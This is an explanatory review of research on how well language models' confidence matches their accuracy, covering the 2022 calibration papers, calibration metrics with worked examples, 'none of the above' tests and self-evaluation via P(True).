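# Language model self-evaluation and calibration studies of 2022

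## Calibration and how it is measured in a language model

A language model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns to its answers match how often those answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% probability should be correct. Calibration has long been used in statistics and weather forecasting. In 2022 two research groups used it to test whether a large language model holds usable information about which of its answers are right. In May, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to write a confidence next to each answer in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. In July, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic published a much wider set of experiments in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Both groups gave honesty as their motive, since a system can report its confidence faithfully only if it has an accurate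 estimate to report.

### From scores to probabilities

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score of token $k$, $K$ is the size of the vocabulary and $T$ is the temperature. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. Take three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the first gets a probability of 67%. At T = 2 the distribution is flatter and the first token's share falls to 51%; at T = 0.5 it is sharper and the share rises to 87%. The ranking stays the same throughout, because dividing every score by the same positive number cannot change their order. Mattei and Loureiro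 (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove something stronger: among all linear adjustments of the scores, temperature is the only one that never changes which option comes first. (This is why it later served as a repair for overconfident models.)

To generate text, a program picks a token from the model's probability distribution over possible next tokens, appends it to the text and repeats. It can draw the token at random according to these probabilities or always take the most probable one, which is greedy decoding. "Sampling at T = 1" means drawing at random from the model's unadjusted probabilities.

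A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. For each token in the training text, the training procedure computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, and adjusts the model to reduce it. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true frequencies, so there is some reason to expect a base model to be calibrated, at least for next tokens. This calibration may not carry over to the correctness of answers. Mattei and Loureiro distinguish the two as next-token and semantic calibration, and describe base models as somewhat well calibrated on both.

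Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a later stage of training with a different target. People compare a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses that the second model scores highly. This target does not require the language model's probabilities to match frequencies.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and tested models on it with and without examples. In the zero-shot condition, the prompt contained a one-line introduction and the question. In the few-shot condition, it also included up to five solved questions before the one to be answered. Both prompts ended with "Answer:", and the researchers recorded the probabilities the model assigned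 to A, B, C and D as the next token. Few-shot prompting changes only the model's input, while fine-tuning trains the model further on examples and so changes the model itself.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the definition that both 2022 papers build on. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the model's answer, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the probability attached to the answer. The model is perfectly calibrated if

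$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1].$$

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, because a single answer given with 80% confidence is either right or wrong. It differs from accuracy, which is the share of answers that are right. A model that assigns 30% confidence to every answer and gets 30% of them right is perfectly calibrated but inaccurate.

A model that gives every answer the same confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. It lacks discrimination, which means having higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. Discrimination depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model can rank its answers perfectly even if every confidence is far too high or far too low.

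### Four measures on one example

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 with 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. Its overall accuracy is 65%.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each, weighted by the number of predictions there:

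$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The first bin has a gap of 0.20 and the second a gap of 0, so the ECE is 0.10. Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps, averages them, and takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. Here it is $\sqrt{(0.04 + 0)/2} \approx 0.14$.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $c_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

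$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

At 90% confidence, each right answer adds 0.01 to the total and each wrong answer adds 0.81. At 60%, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The model's 70 right and 30 wrong answers at 90% add 0.7 and 24.3, and its 60 right and 40 wrong answers at 60% add 9.6 and 14.4. The total is 49, which divided by 200 answers gives a score of 0.245. A model with no information could say 50% every time and score 0.25, which is only slightly worse.

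AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The 130 right and 70 wrong answers form 9,100 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 2,800 pairs and ties in 4,500, so the AUROC is (2,800 + 2,250) / 9,100 ≈ 0.555. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

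Changing the confidences while leaving the answers alone separates the measures:

| Confidence attached to the same 200 answers | ECE | RMS error | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as above | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.245 | 0.555 |
| 70% and 60% (first group corrected) | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 |
| 65% for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.228 | 0.5 |
| 51% if right, 50% if wrong | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.244 | 1 |

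The third row shows a known weakness of ECE. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model can push its ECE towards zero by always predicting its average accuracy. The Brier score does not have this fault, because it is lowest only when the probabilities match the true frequencies. But it combines calibration and discrimination in one number, so the first and last rows have almost the same Brier score despite having opposite defects. Only the other columns show which defect each row has.

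ECE figures from different papers are hard to compare, and a difference of a percentage point or two probably means little. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each, a variant that Lin and colleagues call mean absolute deviation. For ECE, Kadavath and colleagues also counted only the most probable option of each question, which gave a larger error than counting every option would have, though their calibration charts plot every option. Minderer and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, warn that estimates of ECE can be strongly biased.

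### The probability of a string and the probability of a claim

All of these measures need one confidence per answer, and a language model does not directly supply one. What it supplies is the probability of a string of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$ following a question $x$, which is a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

A model asked who was the first president of the United States might put 40% on the complete answer "Washington", 35% on "George Washington" and 20% on longer versions such as "George Washington, the first US president" (the figures are invented). These answers all make the same claim, which gets 95% of the probability in total, but no single string gets more than 40%. Longer answers also tend to get lower probabilities, because each added token multiplies the string's probability by at most 1. Lin and colleagues note that token probabilities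 express uncertainty over how to word a claim, whereas a person who calls something likely is expressing uncertainty about the claim itself.

Wording can have a large effect. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the correct description of a person who had practised for months for a driving test was "devoted". The model gave that word a probability of 0.04, but when the researchers replaced it with "dedicated", the probability was 0.94. They tried to correct for wording by translating each candidate answer into German and back, then adding up the probabilities of the variants. This lowered ECE from 0.144 to 0.122 on their hardest test, a modest gain. Such sums are possible for short answers, but Lin and colleagues note that the set of paraphrases of a complex claim is vast and has no clear boundary.

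The probability a model assigns to an answer's text depends partly on how the answer is worded, and the two 2022 papers avoid this problem in different ways. Kadavath and colleagues label the possible answers with letters, so that each answer corresponds to a single token regardless of its wording. Lin and colleagues have the model state its confidence in its output text. This stated confidence, called a verbalized probability, applies to the answer however it is phrased.

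### What earlier studies had found

In earlier work, Guo and colleagues compared image classifiers and found that newer, deeper and more accurate networks were worse calibrated. On a standard set of images in 100 classes, a 5-layer network had an ECE of 4.9%, while a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, with confidence well above its accuracy. They argue that a large network soon classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, and can then reduce its loss further only by becoming more confident. Adjusting the deeper network's outputs with a single temperature, fitted on separate data, reduced its ECE to 1.3%.

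GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), looked no better calibrated. In zero-shot tests, Hendrycks and colleagues found that its average confidence in a subject differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points, and that the correlation between the two across subjects was only 0.63. Few-shot prompting reduced the largest gap to 14 points and raised the correlation to 0.81. Some confident errors were near misses. When asked how many chromosomes human somatic cells contain, the model answered 23, the number of pairs, with 97.5% confidence. Comparing averages by subject is fairly crude because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out. A model that gave 90% confidence to half its answers and 50% to the rest would show no gap if it got 70% of each half right.

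Jiang and colleagues asked whether the probabilities of three smaller language models, T5, BART and GPT-2, were calibrated on question answering, and answered with "a relatively emphatic no". Their main model, a 3-billion-parameter T5 that other researchers had fine-tuned on questions and answers, had an ECE of 0.095 on one group of multiple-choice tests and 0.222 on the MMLU questions. These figures cover every candidate answer, and the ECE for top answers alone would probably have been higher. More fine-tuning and a fitted temperature cut the MMLU figure to 0.075. However, the fitted temperature of 1.35 was not the best value for the first group of evaluation tests, which was 1.13.

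Jiang and colleagues found that the 11-billion-parameter version of the same model was both more accurate and better calibrated than the 3-billion one, the opposite of the pattern in image classifiers. They suggested that language models learn from so much text that the size of the dataset no longer limits them. The larger version had an ECE of 0.175 on MMLU before any repair.

In December 2021, Rae and colleagues at DeepMind described Gopher, a base model with 280 billion parameters, in *Scaling Language Models*. They scored lettered options by their probabilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues had done, and found that Gopher's predictions on MMLU were calibrated. Gopher also answered 60% of the questions correctly, compared with 44% for GPT-3. Both teams used the lettered format, so it alone cannot explain the better calibration. The stronger model and the different way of measuring calibration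 may each account for part of it. Kadavath and colleagues say this brief result led them to experiment with multiple-choice formats.

### The models in the two 2022 papers

Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models from the same family, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each was trained on 850 billion tokens of text, about a tenth of it code. The range of sizes let them check whether calibration improves with scale. They left out smaller models, which did poorly on many of the tests, and looked only briefly at versions with RLHF. Besides multiple-choice questions, they studied two quantities they defined themselves. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability a model assigns, before answering a question, to getting it right.

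They drew the solved examples in their few-shot prompts at random from the test sets themselves, which affects several results. Few-shot scores therefore come from a model that has just seen questions of the same kind with their answers, which makes the test easier than an unfamiliar one.

Lin and colleagues used a single model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They fine-tuned it on some kinds of arithmetic and then tested it out of distribution, on other kinds. They also tried smaller models, but these got so many problems wrong that a constant confidence of 0% would have been reasonably well calibrated.

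## Multiple-choice and true/false questions

Calibration is simplest to test on multiple-choice questions, because the whole answer can be a single token. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest base model was well calibrated on a wide range of these questions, but its calibration depended on the question format.

### Answering with a letter

Their largest set of questions came from BIG-bench, a public collection of tasks that many researchers had contributed. Its default prompt lists the options, and the model has to write out the one it picks. Kadavath and colleagues put a letter before each option, so that the model only had to give the letter. An invented question looks like this in the two formats:

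| | Lettered format | BIG-bench default |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which planet is the largest? | Which planet is the largest? |
| Options | (A) Mars, (B) Jupiter, (C) Venus | choice: Mars, choice: Jupiter, choice: Venus |
| Text the model must produce | (B) | Jupiter |

Calibration was worse in the default format than with lettered options. Both prompts show the options, so the difference probably comes from how the model answers. In the default format, it answers with the option's text, so long options get less probability than short ones, and some probability goes to strings that match no option exactly, such as "It is Jupiter". Letters avoid both problems because each option is a single token.

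Kadavath and colleagues also considered it crucial that the model sees the options before it answers, since it would otherwise split its probability among different wordings of the same answer. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested models without showing them the options. They wrote a full statement for each candidate answer (for example, one saying that a person died in Afghanistan and another saying that the person died in Iran) and applied softmax to the statements' log-probabilities to get confidences.

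Most of the models Kissling and colleagues tested were overconfident. For OPT-6.7B, a base model with 6.7 billion parameters, confidence and accuracy differed by 15 percentage points on average. The gap fell to 2 points when they averaged the model's confidence over five phrasings of each statement, counting zero for any phrasing on which it preferred a different answer. This fits the idea that wording causes much of the miscalibration. But counting zeros also lowers confidence, which would narrow the gap for any overconfident model, so the improvement overstates the role of wording.

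### What the 2022 charts show

Kadavath and colleagues published these results almost entirely as charts. Each chart plots the probability the model gave to an option against how often options given that probability were right, so a perfectly calibrated model would follow the diagonal. For all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench combined, the 52-billion-parameter model's curve is close to the diagonal, and smaller models' curves are further from it. ECE falls as models get larger. It is also lower with five solved examples in the prompt than with none, although calibration was typically good even without examples.

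The same pattern held on MMLU and three other tests. QuALITY has questions about long passages, and LogiQA has logic problems that were hard for the models. TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions, and larger models had been less truthful on it in earlier tests. When the models were shown the answer options, the larger ones were no longer less truthful, and the large models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA too.

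The few-shot results make the models look somewhat better than they are because the solved examples came from the test sets. This is especially true on BIG-bench, where the examples came from the same subtask as the question. For MMLU, Kadavath and colleagues mixed examples from all the subjects, so the examples revealed less about the question. The zero-shot results better indicate what a model can do with an unfamiliar test.

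A separate chart compares accuracy with ECE for each BIG-bench task. Kadavath and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1, which makes tasks with different numbers of options comparable. They saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across tasks. Larger models tend to do better on both measures, but a given model's accuracy on a task doesn't indicate how reliable its confidence is on that task.

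The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because ECE is noisy on small tasks. A task with 50 questions has only five predictions in each of the ten bins. If a model were perfectly calibrated and gave 50% confidence to every answer, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 19 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Noise of this size could hide a modest relationship. Pooling all the tasks, as the main chart does, removes most of the noise but lets overconfidence on one task cancel underconfidence on another. Kadavath and colleagues separately plotted some large tasks with fairly bad calibration, so good calibration on BIG-bench as a whole does not guarantee good calibration on a particular task.

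### "None of the above"

A model can do well on all these tests by comparing the options with one another, without judging whether any of them is right. Softmax also discards the information needed for that judgment, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and so do scores of −8, −9 and −10. If the scores measured how plausible each option is, a list of plausible answers and a list of implausible ones could produce the same probabilities.

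Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above" to test whether models could judge options on their own merits. The original answer stayed on the list if the replaced option was wrong, which made "none of the above" another wrong option. If the replaced option was the right one, "none of the above" became the correct answer, and the model could find it only by rejecting every other option.

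When "none of the above" replaced one of the answer options, accuracy on MMLU fell sharply at every model size and calibration got worse. Even the 52B model was strongly biased against "none of the above" and chose it much less often than it was correct. Kadavath and colleagues found this surprising given the five examples in the prompt, and using 20 examples did not help. If correct answers are spread evenly over four letters, and the examples had the same replacement, about 24% of five-example prompts would never show "none of the above" as the correct answer. With 20 examples, the share is about 0.3%. Almost every 20-example prompt would have shown the model that the option is sometimes correct, so a lack of demonstrations cannot explain the bias.

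Some of the fall in accuracy may have come from questions that didn't suit the replacement. Kadavath and colleagues thought it made sense for the vast majority of MMLU. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, used GPT-4o to check which questions were suitable, and found an average of 73% in science and technical subjects but only 50% in the social sciences. One question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. With "a fetus" removed, "an embryo" becomes a tempting answer. The labels are rough, since GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 72% of a sample of 200. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, applied a much looser filter and kept 13,346 of the roughly 14,000 questions.

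### The same test on newer models

In every question they kept, both groups replaced the right answer with "none of the above" or a similar phrase, which became the correct choice. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did the same with medical exam questions, and a clinician confirmed for 68 of them that no other option was right. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right answer without replacing it. They told the models to write "ABSTAIN" if no listed option was valid, and warned that a wrong choice would lose a point. Nearly all the models in these four studies had been trained to follow instructions, unlike the base models of 2022.

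| Test | Model | Accuracy with the right answer listed | Correct rejections with it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sánchez Salido and colleagues, MMLU | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66% | 9% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% |
| | o3-mini | 89% | 65% |
| | DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% |
| Tam and colleagues, MMLU | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90% | 60% |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 91% | 66% |
| Bedi and colleagues, medicine | Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 43% |
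| | DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
| Kim and Jung, mathematics | Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 79% |
| | GPT-5 | 98% | 88% |
| Kim and Jung, mixed subjects | GPT-5-mini | 94% | 54% |

The weakness has shrunk a great deal but persists. GPT-3.5-Turbo did far worse than the 25% it would have got by guessing. The smallest falls in accuracy were mostly in models that reason at length before answering, and in mathematics. Tam and colleagues plausibly suggest that a model can work out the answer to a mathematical problem first and then notice that it is missing from the list. In business ethics, where the falls were among the largest, there is nothing to work out in advance, so the model has to weigh the options themselves.

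Ignorance explains only part of the remaining errors. Kim and Jung looked separately at questions that a model had answered correctly in every one of several runs. When the right option was removed, GPT-5 still picked a wrong one on 10% of these questions, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19%. Changing the stated penalty for a wrong choice from half a point to two points made almost no difference, but the instructions mattered much more. Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option in 31% of cases when the prompt mentioned only the penalty, and in 9% when it stated that there might be no valid option. The model could evidently reject a list with no valid option much more often than it did by default.

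Two studies measured models' confidence as well as their choices. In *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026), six models that answer questions about videos gave "none of the above" a probability near zero, and were about as confident in a wrong option as they had been before the right one was removed. Tam and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's confidence fell by only 3 percentage points on average. Judging options only relative to each other would produce this pattern, since removing the best option makes the next best the top choice.

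If "none of the above" is always correct on such a test, a high score is hard to interpret, because a model could earn it by always choosing that option. In *RealFin* (2026), a test on finance questions, several models correctly chose "none of the above" more than 85% of the time but gave a valid reason in only 8–30% of cases. To detect this problem, other tests include questions where the option is wrong. In *DialToM* (2026), which asks how a conversation will continue, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 53–99% of the cases with no right answer, and wrongly chose the option when a right answer was listed roughly one-tenth as often.

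*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error on QuALITY, one of the 2022 datasets, by adding a "none of these" option that was correct for 40% of the questions. Gemma 3 12B, a small model, chose a false answer on 56% of the questions where "none of these" was correct, and wrongly chose "none of these" on 15% of the others. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 10% and 18%. Gemini had scored 95.5% without the extra option, so it was now rejecting many correct answers that it would otherwise have chosen. The 2022 bias against choosing "none of these" has therefore faded in the strongest model tested, and may have reversed.

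These results leave two explanations for the failure in 2022. The models may have been unable to judge options independently, or, as Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest, they may have learned from online exam questions that "none of the above" is usually wrong. An expectation about that phrase cannot fully explain the failure, because Kim and Jung's models also failed when no such option was listed. But the models must have had some ability to judge options independently, since a plain instruction improved it considerably.

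Training can also change how readily a model chooses "none of the above". Tam and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on modified questions. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 58% when "none of the above" was correct, but fell from 64% to 55% when that option was wrong. The model improved overall, though part of the gain came from choosing the option more often.

### True or false

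Kadavath and colleagues also sought independent judgements by showing the model one answer at a time. The prompt gives a question and a proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). The model divides probability only between True and False, so the question's other options can't raise or lower P(True). The P(True) values for a question's four options need not add up to 1, and all four can be low if all the options are bad.

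"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" turned each multiple-choice question into two true/false items, one with the correct answer and one with a randomly chosen wrong option. On BIG-bench, the 52B model was well calibrated over most of the range but overconfident near the ends: fewer answers were correct than it implied when P(True) was close to 1, and more were correct than it implied when P(True) was close to 0. Results on MMLU were similar, and accuracy and calibration again improved with model size. The same model had failed to use "none of the above" properly, yet it could give fairly reliable probabilities for single answers, which suggests that the question format caused much of the trouble in 2022.

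The test is easier than real use in two ways. First, exactly half the proposed answers are correct, so a model that assigned every answer a 50% probability would be perfectly calibrated. The larger models did better than that, since they also distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Second, a wrong option picked at random is often not tempting. Judging answers that the model had produced itself was harder.

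In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) tested this contrast between lists and single judgements on three "decision models" released in 2026, which return probabilities over a list of choices instead of text. One question asked which of two tennis players was older, and the model had to select every passage that helped to answer it. Two of the ten passages were needed, each giving one player's date of birth. A model called Jev gave them 93% and 7%. When Munot asked about each passage separately, the probabilities of "yes" were 31% and 14%. The probabilities in the list had to add up to 100%, so the 7% was low only because the other passage had received most of the total.

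Munot also filled lists with five identical copies of a correct choice. Each copy should have received a 20% share, but the average gap between the highest and lowest shares ranged from 17 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model and the dataset. A choice's share evidently depends partly on its place in the list.

Asking separate yes/no questions did not solve the problem for these models. Their ECE on such questions was only 3–9 percentage points, but many of the answers were easy rejections, with a probability of "yes" below 10%. Without those answers, the ECE was 8–18 points. The good calibration found on true/false questions in 2022 therefore does not necessarily hold for other systems, or for tests where correct answers are rare.

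### Why predicting text should produce calibration

Kadavath and colleagues showed that base models are calibrated on these questions but did not explain why. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation that also covers free-form answers. They sample many answers to a question from the model and group those that mean the same, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" go in the same group. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, and the model is right if that group matches the correct answer. Lettered questions are a special case in which each letter is its own group.

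Suppose that on all questions where a model's confidence is 70%, it is right only 60% of the time. It could then improve by a simple rule: whenever the top group has 70% of the probability, reduce it to 60% and scale up everything else to fill the gap. The part of the average loss that depends on this split is

$$-0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the top group. At $p = 0.7$ it is 0.696, and at $p = 0.6$ it is 0.673. The rest of the loss, which depends on the wording within each group, stays the same. A model trained to minimise loss should not miss such an easy gain.

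Nakkiran and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They consider every adjustment that multiplies the probability of all strings in the top group by a factor that depends only on the model's confidence $c$, and then rescales the total to 1:

$$\tilde p(z \mid x) \;\propto\; p(z \mid x)\, e^{\tau(c)} \quad \text{if } z \text{ is in the top group,}$$

with other strings keeping their original weight. The function $\tau$ can take a different value between −1 and 1 at each level of confidence. The theorem states that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its average loss. It holds for any model, any set of questions and any rule for grouping answers.

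Starting from no adjustment, the loss changes with $\tau(c)$ at a rate equal to the confidence $c$ minus the accuracy at that confidence. In the example this rate is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so lowering $\tau$ a little reduces the loss. If confidence equals accuracy at every level, the rate is zero everywhere. The loss is also convex in $\tau$ (its graph curves upwards), so a point with zero slope is the minimum and no larger adjustment can reduce the loss.

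The theorem alone does not prove that real models are calibrated, because training may not have found every adjustment of this kind that would help. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that training finds the adjustments that are easy to learn, and support this with partial results. They argue that an adjustment is easy to learn when the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed over the groups. Otherwise, it cannot determine at the first word whether to raise or lower the probability of the top answer. A question with lettered options meets this condition automatically, because the distribution over the first token is the distribution over answers.

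This gives three predictions:

- Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly.
- Reinforcement learning and similar training on preferences can destroy calibration, because it pursues a different target from the prediction loss.
- Reasoning step by step before answering can also destroy it, because the model cannot foresee where its reasoning will end.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions, all with open answers. Each prompt contained five examples and asked for a short phrase, a full sentence or, in math, step-by-step reasoning. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1. A separate language model grouped the answers by meaning where simple text matching was not enough.

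Nearly all base models were calibrated when they answered directly, and it made little difference whether they used a phrase or a sentence. Many instruction-trained models were overconfident. In one family, a version trained only to imitate example responses stayed fairly well calibrated, while further training on preferences caused clear overconfidence.

Base models became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. Their most common answer was nearly always right on the school-level problems, but different chains of reasoning reached different answers, so the share of samples that gave the most common answer was much lower than its accuracy.

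Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. For each of five models, they trained a small add-on to predict the spread of the model's answers from the question alone. When the add-on predicted this spread well, the model tended to be well calibrated. This is a correlation on one set of mathematical problems, but it does test the theory, because predicting the spread did not require knowing the correct answers.

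The theory may also help explain the results for "none of the above". It predicts calibration only on questions that resemble the training text. If exam questions online rarely have "none of the above" as the right answer, the theory does not predict calibration on a test where it is right a quarter of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect different results on TruthfulQA, because it concentrates on misconceptions, yet Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on it. The theory does not explain this result, but the result does not contradict it, because the theory does not rule out calibration on other kinds of questions.

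### Does calibration depend on size?

Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. Nakkiran and colleagues found no such link for base models that answer directly, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were remarkably well calibrated. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers often do not publish training details, and they found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error. They note that this differs from the 2022 trend, which concerns another kind of calibration.

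The difference in method is probably most of the explanation. To answer a lettered question, a model has to match each letter to its option and then express its judgement in a single token. A small model that does this badly may favour a letter for reasons unrelated to the content, which makes it poorly calibrated on the test regardless of what it knows about the subject. Sampling free-form answers does not require this skill. If this explanation is right, the improvement with size found in 2022 was partly an improvement in the ability to use the format.

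Kissling and colleagues provide some evidence for this, since they tested several sizes from each model family. With a single phrasing of each statement, larger models were better calibrated in every family of generative models. The average gap fell from 30 to 15 percentage points between the smallest and largest OPT models, and from 17 to 9 between Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Averaging confidence over five phrasings removed the trend in Llama (4 points for the smallest model and 5 for the largest) but not in OPT, where the gap fell from 12 points to 2. So sensitivity to wording explains the effect of size in some families but not all.

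The models also differ. The 2022 trend comes from four models from one developer, while Nakkiran and colleagues compared many models from several developers. Most of those models were newer, and a small model from 2024 may resemble a much larger one from 2022. Testing the same base models on the same questions, with both lettered and free answers, would separate these explanations. Until someone does that, the 2022 trend is good evidence that larger models are better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but weak evidence that calibration in general requires a large model.

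## Asking a model whether its own answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues also had models judge their own answers to open-ended questions, using the true/false prompt that had worked well on human-written answers. Lin and colleagues had tried a similar signal on GPT-3 two months earlier. With solved examples in the prompt, the largest model's probabilities for its own answers were reasonably well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues also suggested, on weaker evidence, that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them.

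### How P(True) works

The researchers sampled an answer from the model at T = 1. They then put the question and that answer into the true/false prompt and recorded P(True), the probability of "(A) True".

Kadavath and colleagues expected a model's own answers to be harder for it to judge than human-written options. A sampled answer is already plausible under the model, so the model's wrong answers may look much like its right ones. The model might also be overconfident about its own samples.

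They therefore tried a variant that shows the model more of its own samples. In their example, the question is who was the third president of the United States, and the five samples are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington. The prompt lists all five as "brainstormed ideas", and the model then judges only one of them, James Monroe. The correct verdict is False, because the third president was Jefferson. The list gives the model rival answers to compare and shows that Jefferson came up twice and Monroe once.

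### Results on five kinds of task

Three of the test sets require short answers: TriviaQA (trivia questions), LAMBADA (filling in a missing word in a passage) and a set of arithmetic problems. The other two require long answers: GSM8K, where the model writes out its reasoning for a school-level word problem, and HumanEval, where it writes a Python function that must pass a set of tests.

Zero-shot P(True) was poorly calibrated. Typical values were close to 50%, and nearly all the arithmetic answers got more than 50%. The 52B model still gave noticeably higher values to right answers than to wrong ones. "Zero-shot" is a loose description here, because the first prompt the researchers tried, which produced these results, contained six examples they had written themselves, three true and three false.

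Calibration was good when the prompt instead contained 20 solved examples from the same test, but the extra examples did little to improve AUROC. One likely reason is that the examples show how often the model's answers are right. If 30% of its answers are correct, 20 random examples will reveal that share to within about 10 percentage points, and the model can shift all its probabilities accordingly.

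Showing the model the brainstormed samples improved results significantly on all the short-answer tasks, but less on GSM8K and HumanEval. This makes sense if the benefit comes from seeing which answers agree, since it is easier to recognize matching trivia answers than programs that do the same thing. Combining 20 examples with brainstormed samples gave the best Brier score on every task.

Kadavath and colleagues also used P(True) as a filter. The 52B model was much more accurate on answers with a P(True) above 0.5 than on all its answers. On GSM8K and HumanEval, this filter seemed to work better with the six fixed examples than with 20 examples from the test, possibly because the answers are so long.

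Some of the Brier scores are misleading. On arithmetic, GSM8K and HumanEval, the smallest models had very good scores because they got almost everything wrong. Compare two invented models:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are right | 2% | 50% |
| P(True) values | 0% for every answer | 80% for half the answers (80% of them right), 20% for the rest (20% right) |
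| Brier score | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Brier score from always giving the average accuracy | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The small model has the better Brier score but cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The small models' calibration charts on these tasks are uninformative for the same reason, as were Lin and colleagues' results for smaller models.

### Does checking improve faster than answering?

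The gap between a model's overall accuracy and its accuracy on the answers it accepted grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that verification improves faster than generation. But the gap can grow without any improvement in verification. Suppose models of every size accept 80% of their right answers and 20% of their wrong ones. A model that is right 2% of the time would be right on 7.5% of the answers it accepts, a gain of 5.5 points. A model that is right 30% of the time would be right on 63% of them, a gain of 33 points.

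A better test in the same paper separates checking from answering by having models of each size judge samples from models of every size. AUROC measured how well they told correct samples from incorrect ones. Samples from smaller models were easier to judge, whichever model was judging. Larger models were better judges, even of their own samples, whose errors are harder to spot. These results don't show that checking improves faster than answering, because the experiments never measured the two on a common scale.

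Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, tested self-evaluation on newer base models. They sampled 128 answers to each question, had the same model score each answer, and measured how much accuracy rose when they kept only the answers that scored well. One of their scores, the probability the model assigns to the word "Correct", is essentially P(True).

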